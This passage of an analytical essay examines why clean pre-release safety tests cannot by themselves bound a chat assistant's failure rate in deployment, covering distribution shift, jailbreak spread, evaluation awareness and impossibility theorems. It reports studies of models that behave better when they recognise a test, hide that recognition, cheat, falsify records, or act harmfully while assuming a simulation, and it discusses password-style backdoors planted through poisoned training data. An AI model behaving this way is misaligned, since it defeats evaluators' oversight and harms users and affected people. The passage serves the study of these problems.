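A certificate for $p_D$ also assumes that D stays the same after the developer calculates it. But customers learn what an assistant does well and bring it harder work, so even a perfect sample of last year's conversations tests the assistant only on last year's use. OpenAI warns that people's use of AI has changed significantly in a few years, so older public conversations may not show the failures, or the failure rates, of current traffic.

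Attackers can change D much faster. Suppose one message in ten million contains a jailbreak that works half the time. In ten million messages, it causes half a failure on average. If someone posts it on a popular forum and it then appears in one message in 1,000, it causes about 5,000 failures in the same number of messages. Only the mix of requests has changed, because the chance of failure on each message is the same as before.

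Attackers also choose their inputs according to where the model fails. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can make a harmful answer over a million times as likely. An attacker who discovers such a wording will keep using it, so the average over all wordings matters little. If the developer blocks that wording, attackers will move on to another weakness. D therefore depends partly on the model and can change with each release.

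### The model may recognise the test

Even a test that copied customers' messages exactly could mislead if the model noticed that it was being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. If the model recognizes the test from the prompt's wording, the developer faces covariate shift, because customers would not have written that prompt. If it recognizes the test from something outside the recorded input, such as suspiciously tidy data from a tool, the developer faces conditional shift, because the same recorded input has a different chance of failure in deployment.

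Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Depending on the model, a random evaluation was rated more test-like than a random record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. Which model wrote the replies in a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of models, so the comparison data need care. Li and colleagues did not measure models' tendency to consider unprompted whether they are being tested and act on the conclusion, which they treat as separate from the ability to recognise tests when asked.

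Many recent models wonder, unprompted, whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

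Other tests give much lower figures. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous requests to models that control robots, models voiced suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%, so the newer model recognised tests more often but mentioned them less.

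The difference between the test and deployment rates matters more to a developer than either rate alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam voices suspicion of being tested about as often on safety tests as on deployment prompts, except on the jailbreak test. It cautions that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. OpenAI looked for a broader behavior, reasoning about how a task might be graded or monitored, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found far more awareness on traditional evaluations than in production, while rates on replayed traffic were within a factor of 2.6 of production rates.

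### When recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model recognises a fraction $a$ of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but would otherwise fail on them as often as on the rest. A bound of $u$ on its failure rate in the test then gives a bound of only $u/(1-a)$ on its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test. If Mythos 5.2 behaved this way in the 96% of episodes where it considered whether it was being tested, a bound of 0.1% would become 2.5%, as if only 120 of 3,000 prompts had counted.

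More prompts would not help if the model recognised the whole evaluation at once. Kaur observes that when a model settles on one policy for the entire test, that single decision limits how much testers can learn from all the results together. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognising the evaluation at the start and behaving well throughout. Even a million clean answers could not reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a tenth.

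It is less clear whether real models behave like this. The strongest recent sign comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

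Older models, by contrast, seemed to give more deceptive answers when prompts looked artificial. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 artificial role-play prompts to look more like real use, and deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average. They attribute the fall to evaluation awareness, but the rewriting may also have changed the task. In one example, the original prompt has the model play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while the new version asks for advice on doing so. A model might refuse the second even if it recognised both as tests. By the researchers' measure, only 26% of the rewritten prompts looked like real use, up from 15% of the originals.

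Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar production situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap with production was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective. The line that peralice added may have been so effective because it also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

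Recognizing a test therefore seems to matter most when the model has a view, right or wrong, about what the test rewards. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But across the benchmark, awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

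A model's remarks about being tested sometimes have little or no effect on its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or deleting such remarks changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It also raises the possibility that models learn about evaluations in training and behave more safely during them without ever mentioning it.

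Improvements in a model's test results can be hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, OpenAI found that its o3 model falsified them in 95.2% of runs late in capability training but only 0.7% by release. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders, and the researchers could not yet tell which.

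Looking inside a model can help detect test awareness that it does not voice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the measured failure rate for test awareness without knowing the direction of its effect.

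A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in its evaluation. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

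A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment if the model recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

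## Why test results alone cannot bound deployment risk

No formula can derive a useful limit on $p_D$ from the developer's 3,000 clean results without some assumption about deployment. Two hypothetical assistants show why.

### Two assistants with the same test record

The sound assistant never fails. The flawed assistant gives the same answers, except that it fails on half of the messages with an attached document. Messages with an attached document make up one in 100,000 of the developer's stock of prompts but 10% of what customers will send. The flawed assistant therefore fails on 0.0005% of inputs under T and 5% under D.

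The argument that the developer cannot tell them apart has four premises:

1. The developer learns about the assistant only from its answers to random inputs from T.
2. Nothing else that the developer knows rules out either assistant.
3. The two assistants differ only on a region of inputs that T rarely or never produces.
4. D often produces inputs from that region.

A random draw of 3,000 prompts includes no attached document 97% of the time, and in that case the two assistants have identical test results. Their failure rates in deployment still differ greatly, and the developer has no grounds for ruling out the possibility that it has the worse one. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting a premise, for example by inspecting the model's internals or by arguing that trained models do not fail so abruptly.

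The 0.0998% certificate is true of both assistants, because it limits only $p_T$. Suppose the developer had a valid rule for calculating a 95% certificate for $p_D$ from the same results. The rule must give the flawed assistant a limit of 5% or more in at least 95% of tests. The sound assistant's record differs from the flawed one's in at most 3% of tests, so the rule must also give the sound assistant, which never fails, a limit of 5% or more in at least 92% of tests. If T never produces the region, the region could make up all of D and the assistant could fail on all of it. A valid rule must then give a limit of 100% in at least 95% of tests.

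### The error that no passive test can avoid

Srivastava proves a general version for a passive evaluator, who draws inputs independently from T and sees only the answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the region's share of T, $\beta$ its share of D, and $L$ the difference between the failure rates inside and outside it. (Srivastava writes $\delta$ for $\beta$, but here $\delta$ is already the permitted error probability of a certificate.) The two models' deployment failure rates then differ by $\beta L$.

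The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time, it is 0.1. TV also determines how well anyone can tell the distributions apart from a single observation. If the observation is equally likely to come from either one, the best possible guesser picks the right distribution with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, which is 55% for one coin toss.

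Le Cam's two-point method reduces estimating $p_D$ to guessing which of two assistants produced a test record. Suppose a fair coin chooses one of the assistants, and the evaluator estimates $p_D$ from that assistant's test record. An estimate nearer to the other assistant's failure rate is off by at least $\beta L/2$. Even the best guesser picks the wrong assistant with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two assistants' test records, so the evaluator makes an error this large with at least that probability. The average error is therefore at least $(\beta L/4)(1-\mathrm{TV})$.

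To limit TV, imagine running both assistants on the same $n$ inputs. Their records can differ only if at least one input falls in the region, and the chance that none does is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The distance between the records is thus at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which gives

$$\text{average error}\ \ge\ \frac{\beta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The expected error must be at least this large for at least one of the two assistants. In the example, $\beta=0.1$, $L=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.00001$ and $n=3{,}000$, so the bound is 1.2 percentage points, about twelve times the certified limit on $p_T$. A slightly sharper calculation replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2, which doubles the bound.

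The table keeps $\beta L$ at 5% and varies only how often T produces the region:

| Region's share of T | Chance that 3,000 prompts miss it | Minimum error (percentage points) | Prompts for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.06 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 0.93 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.21 | 300,000 |
| None | 100% | 1.25 | No number is enough |

The last column again comes from the rule of three. A test message in the region may not reveal the flaw, since the flawed assistant answers half of those messages properly.

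More data from T helps only if T covers the region at all. Learning theorists had already proved similar impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, in which a program learns from one distribution and makes predictions on another.

### Testers who choose their own prompts

A tester who sent the flawed assistant ten messages with attached documents would expose it 99.9% of the time. The passive bound doesn't apply here because the tester chooses the inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from T.

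Srivastava's second theorem covers adaptive evaluators, who may send any input and choose each one in light of the earlier answers. It needs a less obvious region than attached documents. A random hash function scatters the region over all possible inputs, so that each new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of belonging to it whatever the evaluator has already seen. The chance of reaching it in $n$ attempts is then at most $n\varepsilon$, and the worst-case expected error is at least

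$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-n\varepsilon).$$

The formula has $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\beta$. With the numbers from the example, the minimum error falls from 1.2 percentage points to about one in 800,000. This is because a randomly scattered region makes up, on average, the same small share of D as of T, so the flawed model's average deployment failure rate is only 0.0005%, far below the developer's certified limit. The theorem shows that rare failures are hard to find, but it gives no reason to expect a large difference between test and deployment. Srivastava acknowledges this limitation.

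Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain a large difference against an adaptive evaluator. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. In the third theorem, an input has two halves and belongs to the region if they match under such a function. The deployment environment has the key and produces only matching inputs, so $\beta=1$. Random test inputs almost never match. According to the theorem, no evaluator with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one much better than chance.

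The evaluator must also lack any means of computing the function forwards, which cryptographers call a forward oracle. With one, the evaluator could choose one half of an input, calculate the other and reach the region on the first attempt. Srivastava states that the result then no longer holds. The result therefore applies better to an outside evaluator than to the chat assistant's developer, who holds the model's weights and could in principle extract the function from them.

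The proof is incomplete even with that restriction. It covers only evaluators who reverse the function, compute it forwards or guess at random, but some functions have values that anyone can predict without the key. For example, RSA, the best-known candidate for a trapdoor function, raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after a division. Since 1 to any power is 1, an input with 1 in both halves always matches.

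### Whether the results of 2026 undermine the assumption

Nobody has proved that trapdoor one-way functions exist, and AI systems made striking progress on related problems in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time of at least $2^{cv}$ for formulas with $v$ variables and some constant $c>0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new running time as a polynomial factor times

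$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a similar result from an internal Claude model. These algorithms are faster than the hypothesis allowed but still much slower than polynomial time. They don't refute Srivastava's assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time methods of reversing the function. A proof that P equals NP would refute it, because anyone could then reverse such functions efficiently. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes the P versus NP problem as still open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

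An attack on cryptography that Anthropic published at the end of November is more worrying, though it doesn't refute the assumption either. It targets two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on lattice mathematics. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the attack would take a quantum computer far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, and a panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers, which is the kind Srivastava's evaluator has.

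Two days later, the NSA and two other US offices disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat and named no algorithms. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that these discoveries are unpublished and separate from the lattice papers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Even if Valsorda is right, a break at one key size would not show how the difficulty grows with longer keys, and Srivastava's argument requires only one family of functions to remain secure.

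The argument about testing does not depend on any of this, because a large difference is possible without cryptography. In the adaptive construction, the region makes up an average share $\varepsilon$ of D only because D stays fixed while someone scatters the region at random. A developer who has never seen D cannot assume that the two are unrelated. Attackers who search for a model's weaknesses after release, for example, concentrate their messages wherever it fails. If D gives the scattered region a share $\beta$, the same proof yields a minimum error of

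$$\frac{\beta L}{4}(1-n\varepsilon)$$

against any adaptive evaluator, however powerful its computers. With the earlier numbers, that is 1.2 percentage points again. The evaluator's difficulty is ignorance of D, which faster computers don't cure.

### Looking inside the model

The first premise restricts the developer to the model's answers. Srivastava proposes relaxing it with a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether an input lies in the region. The developer runs the probe on deployment inputs and uses the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the fraction it flags, as for an imperfect judge. If a probe with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of customers' messages, the formula gives an estimate of about 9% for the share that lie in the region.

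The remedy requires a random sample of deployment inputs, which the developer does not have before release. It also requires a known sensitivity, and measuring that takes confirmed examples from the region that testing has not reached. Interpretability research might supply a probe for a suspected flaw, but it is harder to see how anyone would validate a probe for a flaw nobody has imagined.

Srivastava also gives a formula for how many inputs the method needs. To estimate $p_D$ to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the method would need about 99 million inputs from each distribution, even with a perfect probe. If the probe is imperfect, the method's formula for the failure rate inside the region is also wrong. For a model that fails on every input, it gives a rate of 114% when the probe has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A developer who had random deployment inputs could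 instead run the model on 3,000 of them and, if the judge found no failures, certify that $p_D$ is at most 0.1%. A probe may still be useful for finding flaws, because a tester who learns what triggers it knows where to look next.

### Whether real models fail this way

Srivastava concedes that the theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave like them. This is a fair objection to citing the theorems as evidence that a particular assistant is dangerous. But a certificate's error probability must hold for every model its assumptions allow, so a developer can exclude the flawed assistant only by adding an assumption that rules it out.

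Even an ordinary model can have a region of inputs that testing rarely covers but deployment reaches. In Srivastava's example, a language model is tested on a collection with almost no toxic language, then released to some users who write that way most of the time. The bounds also apply to a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, where the region is every input that doesn't look like a test. They apply too if someone has deliberately hidden bad behaviour in a model.

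A more specific objection is that trained models may fail in similar ways on similar inputs. They learn general habits, so an assistant that mishandles attached documents will probably also mishandle long passages pasted into messages. Suppose pasted passages make up 5% of the test stock and the flawed assistant fails on 4% of them. Its failure rate under T is then 0.2%, and its chance of passing 3,000 prompts without a failure is only about one in 400. In that case the third premise is false, and an ordinary test works well.

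Whether a model is about equally likely to fail on similar prompts is an empirical question. Angell and colleagues found huge differences in risk between paraphrases of one request, which is not very reassuring. Other kinds of failure may spread more evenly across similar prompts, but the developer would need evidence for each kind. The clean test cannot provide that evidence because it contains no failures to compare.

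People who know how developers build assistants can also object that they already know something about a new assistant before it is tested. Perhaps the previous version handled documents well for two years, and the new one differs only slightly. Kaur's method of updating odds takes this knowledge into account. The flawed assistant has a 98.5% chance of a clean test and the sound one a 100% chance, so a clean test multiplies the odds that the assistant is flawed by 0.985. Someone who thought there was a 10% probability of a flaw before the test should lower it to 9.9% afterwards. If that person has good reasons to start from a much lower probability, the assistant may well be safe to release. Confidence in it then comes almost entirely from those reasons, so the developer should publish them alongside the test results.

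### Putting the linking assumption in writing

Kaur lists three requirements for any inference from a safety test to deployment. The test must be large enough, its inputs must represent deployment, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the prompts tested. The certificate formula accounts for test size. The theorems show that the same test results cannot establish the other two requirements or a substitute for them, so the developer has to supply a linking assumption. Others need to see that assumption to judge whether it is plausible.

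"The test prompts are realistic" is too vague for this purpose. Suppose the developer instead assumes that 10% of customers' messages will have documents attached, that the other 90% will resemble the test stock, and that the assistant fails on messages with documents at most ten times as often as on the stock. If $u$ is the certified limit on $p_T$, then

$$p_D\le 0.9u+0.1\times10u=1.9u,$$

which is 0.19% for the clean test of 3,000 prompts.

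A regulator can now challenge each part. The 10% share might be too low for an assistant marketed to law firms. The factor of ten looks arbitrary, but the developer can replace it with evidence. 300 clean answers to randomly chosen messages with documents would limit the failure rate on such messages to 1%, about the same as $10u$. The two certificates together would have an error probability of up to 10%, and the developer would still have to argue that the test documents resemble the ones customers will attach.

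## Bounds that add a measured distance between test and deployment

The linking assumption in the last section rested on guesses about what customers will send. A developer who has some customer messages, perhaps from a trial release or an earlier version of the assistant, can measure how far D is from T and add that distance to the certificate. This doesn't require running the assistant on those messages or judging its answers.

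### Total variation distance

Under covariate shift, the gap between the two failure rates cannot exceed the total variation distance:

$$p_D-p_T\le \mathrm{TV}(T,D).$$

The difference $p_D-p_T$ is at most the total variation distance between T and D. It equals that distance for an assistant that always fails on inputs likelier under D than under T and never fails on others. A certificate that $p_T\le u$ therefore gives $p_D\le u+\mathrm{TV}(T,D)$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version that also allows for conditional shift by adding the average change in the chance of failure on the same input.

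Adding the distance can make the certificate too loose to be useful. In the example of the two assistants, messages with attached documents rise from one in 100,000 under T to 10% under D. Even if everything else matches, the distance is almost 10%, and the certificate rises from 0.1% to 10.1%. This bound is correct for the flawed assistant, which fails 5% of the time, but very loose for the sound one. To keep the certificate below 0.2%, no set of messages could have a share of deployment traffic more than about 0.1 percentage points above its share of the test. A stock made up entirely of jailbreak attempts would be at a distance of nearly 100% from ordinary traffic, which would make the bound useless.

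The developer also cannot measure the distance for text. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), this takes on the order of $N/\log N$ samples for $N$ possible outcomes, or around $10^{97}$ for the $10^{100}$ prompts of twenty tokens. Checking only whether samples come from one known distribution takes fewer samples, but still far too many. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) notes that testing whether $b$-bit strings are uniformly distributed takes about $2^{b/2}$ samples, or $10^{50}$ for $10^{100}$ prompts.

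Some customers send identical greetings, but most longer messages occur only once. Three thousand test prompts and 3,000 customer messages will therefore share almost no text, but so would two samples of 3,000 from the same distribution, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the distributions differ. Training a classifier to tell the two sources apart gives the developer only a lower limit on the distance, and the certificate needs an upper one. The distance must be large if the classifier succeeds, but it could also be large if the classifier fails, because a better one might succeed.

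### Restricting the shape of the failure region

Total variation distance allows for failures on any set of inputs, including sets that no realistic model would fail on. A developer who assumes something about where failures occur can use a smaller distance.

Take an assistant that always fails on inputs in some region $A$ and never fails elsewhere, so that $p_T=T(A)$ and $p_D=D(A)$. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a class $F$ of possible failure regions. If $A$ belongs to $F$, then

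$$p_D=T(A)+\big[D(A)-T(A)\big]\le p_T+d_F(T,D),\qquad d_F(T,D)=\sup_{B\in F}|D(B)-T(B)|.$$

The penalty is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T give to the same set in $F$. If the assistant's answers to the same input can vary, the bound holds when $F$ contains, for every $s$ between 0 and 1, the set of inputs whose chance of failure $q(x)$ exceeds $s$, because $p_D$ is the average over $s$ of the probability that D gives to those sets. Such distances have several names, including discrepancy and, in the paper by Bun and colleagues, fooling distance. If $F$ contains every set, $d_F$ is the total variation distance again.

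When $F$ has finite VC dimension $d$, the developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, meaning inputs without verdicts on the answers. With $m$ inputs from each distribution, let $\hat d_F$ be the largest difference between the two samples. A lemma that Ben-David and colleagues adapt from earlier work then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_F(T,D)\le\hat d_F+2\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

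The developer now needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of possible prompts.

Suppose $F$ contains the regions where a weighted sum of nine features passes a cut-off, so that $d=10$. The developer gives half of the 5% error allowance to the test and half to the distance. With 3,000 inputs from each distribution, the square-root term is 35 percentage points. With a million it is 2.4 points. If the measured difference is 4 points, the certificate is then

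$$0.12\%+4\%+2.4\%\approx6.6\%.$$

Reducing the sampling error to 0.1 points would take about 870 million inputs from each distribution. The measured difference would remain, and for a red-team stock it would probably be close to 100 points, since nine sensible features should separate most jailbreak attempts from ordinary chat. The method is better suited to smaller changes, such as the drift from last month's traffic to this month's.

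To compute $\hat d_F$, the developer can look for the classifier in $F$ that best separates the two samples. If $F$ contains the complement of each of its sets, the distance is 1 minus the sum of that classifier's two error rates. For example, if the best classifier mislabels 30% of test prompts and 20% of customers' messages, the distance is 50 points. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. A training method that finds a worse one will understate the distance, so the certificate may be too low.

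### A length limit and a password

"The failure region lies in $F$" is the linking assumption here, and its plausibility depends on the kind of failure.

Suppose first that the assistant loses track of its instructions in every message longer than some unknown number of words. Let $F$ contain the set of messages longer than $t$ words for every $t$, a class with VC dimension 1. If the shares of test prompts and customers' messages longer than $t$ words differ most at $t = 500$, where they are 4% and 7%, the penalty is 3 percentage points plus sampling error, whatever the true limit is.

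The clean test supports a better bound. The assistant passed every prompt, so the limit must be at least the length of the longest one, say 4,000 words. If 0.2% of customers' messages are longer than that, $p_D$ is at most 0.2%. In general, when failures are deterministic and the set of failing prompts is in $F$, $p_D$ cannot exceed the largest probability under D of any set in $F$ that contains none of the test prompts. This bound ignores differences between T and D that the test has shown to be harmless.

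Now suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the assistant gives harmful answers whenever a message contains a certain string of ten tokens, which has no connection with length. Suppose also that 10% of customers' messages contain the string, no test prompt does, and the length distributions are identical. Then $d_F$ is zero, and the developer certifies 0.1% although the true failure rate is 10%. Neither the test results nor the measured distance would reveal the mistake.

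The developer could add to $F$ the set of messages containing each possible ten-token string. There are $10^{50}$ such strings, but the union bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. A million inputs from each distribution would estimate the differences for all of them to within 1.1 percentage points. If 10% of customers' messages contained a password, the estimates would show the difference, and the certificate would rise above 10%. The certificate would also rise above 10% if 10% of customers pasted in the same email footer, because the developer cannot tell a password from a footer using unlabelled messages.

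An arbitrary password is thus no obstacle if $F$ allows for it and customers are already using it. The same calculation covers every region that a program of up to 1,000 bytes can recognise. With 100 million inputs from each distribution, the sampling error would be about 0.75 points. Bun and colleagues observe that a polynomial number of samples suffices even for all regions that circuits of a given polynomial size can recognise. But computing the distance would mean searching about $2^{8000}$ programs for the one that best separates the samples. The developer would also have to measure again if attackers started sharing a password after the first measurement.

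### The joint error that nobody can observe

The standard theorem on this subject allows the assumption about $F$ to be only approximately true. Ben-David and colleagues wrote it for classifiers, with the example of a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then serves a new user. Let $H$ be a class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, and let $e_T(h)$ and $e_D(h)$ be the error rates of classifier $h$ under the two distributions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

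$$e_D(h)\le e_T(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda.$$

The first term is the error rate in the test. The second compares the two samples of unlabelled inputs. For each pair of classifiers in $H$, $H\Delta H$ contains the set of inputs on which they disagree. Half of $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest difference, over all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rates in the two samples. The square root allows for having only $m$ inputs from each distribution.

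The last term, the joint error, is the smallest total error that any one classifier in $H$ achieves:

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[e_T(h')+e_D(h')\big].$$

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this minimum. Under D, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement under D is at most their disagreement under T plus the distance term, and under T they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So $h$'s error rate under D is at most the sum of $e_T(h)$, the distance term, and $h^*$'s error rates under T and D.

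Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a form of the theorem for a single fixed classifier, which fits the chat assistant. Treat "this input causes no failure" as a prediction that the developer makes for every input. The error rate of that prediction is the failure rate, and the theorem becomes

$$p_D\le p_T+d_F(T,D)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{B\in F}\big[T(A\,\triangle\,B)+D(A\,\triangle\,B)\big],$$

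where $A\,\triangle\,B$ is the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of $A$ and $B$. If the failure region lies in $F$, $\lambda$ is zero and the earlier bound returns. If it doesn't, $\lambda$ measures how badly the best set in $F$ describes the failures.

The theorem remains true for the password only because $\lambda$ includes $p_D$, the quantity being bounded. No set defined by length predicts the failures better than the empty set, so $\lambda$ is $p_T+p_D$, or 10%. As Stavropoulos notes, $\lambda$ generally cannot be estimated without labels from deployment, and a developer with enough judged answers from deployment could calculate a certificate for $p_D$ directly.

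Stavropoulos also tightens the other two terms. Suppose $F$ contains two regions that do not overlap, messages in French and messages with documents. The assistant fails on every French message and on nothing else. French makes up 5% of both distributions, while messages with documents rise from 1% of T to 11% of D. The older bound adds 10 points to the test failure rate, giving 15%. The new one replaces $p_T+d_F$ with

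$$\sup_{B\in F}\big[D(B)-T(A\,\triangle\,B)\big],$$

which is 5%, the correct answer. It counts a region against the assistant only to the extent that the test failures are consistent with it. After a test with no failures there is nothing to locate, and the improvement disappears.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers methods that use labelled examples from T and unlabelled inputs from D. It shows that a small distance and a small $\lambda$ together are enough for successful learning. If only one of them is small, no such method is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift.

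For either insufficient pair, the theorems give distributions for which, whatever the learning method and sample size, some labelling consistent with the assumptions leaves at least a 50% chance that the method returns a classifier that is wrong on at least half of deployment inputs. The proofs resemble the argument with the two assistants. They use two labellings that agree on all the data the method receives but disagree on every deployment input, so any classifier's deployment error rates under the two add up to 100%.

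The simplest construction places points at equal intervals along a line. T uses the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and D uses the even-numbered points, all with label 1. In the chat assistant example, every test prompt has an odd number of characters, every customer's message has an even number, and the assistant fails only on even lengths. It therefore passes the whole test and fails every customer, even though the two length distributions are nearly the same and it treats each input the same way in both settings. $\lambda$ is almost 100% because no length limit separates odd from even.

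Nobody expects an assistant to fail by parity, but the example shows that when inputs hardly ever recur, covariate shift is a much weaker assumption than it often sounds. If no customer's message appears among the test prompts, any pattern of failures in deployment is consistent with the assumption that the model behaves the same way on the same input. This would still be true if each customer message had a tiny probability under T, as long as the test missed nearly all of them.

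The theorems do not rule out learning from labelled deployment examples, or under stronger assumptions about how T and D are related. But Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabelled inputs from D, which are usually much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

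### Algorithms that may reject the deployment distribution

A distance bound always produces a number, even if the number is useless. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose algorithms that may decline to give a guarantee. The algorithm receives labelled examples from T and unlabelled inputs from D, and either rejects or returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

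- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate under D is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if D and T are the same, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Soundness holds for every D, but it requires some rule in a known class to label both distributions perfectly. If no rule does, the permitted error includes a multiple of the joint error $\lambda$, which is provably unavoidable. In one general theorem the multiple is 32, so a joint error of 1% permits an error rate of 32%.

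Most of their algorithms compare moments, which are averages of products of input features. The same idea can certify a fixed assistant. Suppose that for the failure region $A$ there is a polynomial $g$ of low degree that is at least 1 on $A$ and at least 0 elsewhere, and whose average under T exceeds $T(A)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The average of a polynomial depends only on the moments, so if the moments of D and T match,

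$$D(A)\le\mathbb{E}_D[g]\approx\mathbb{E}_T[g]\le T(A)+\varepsilon.$$

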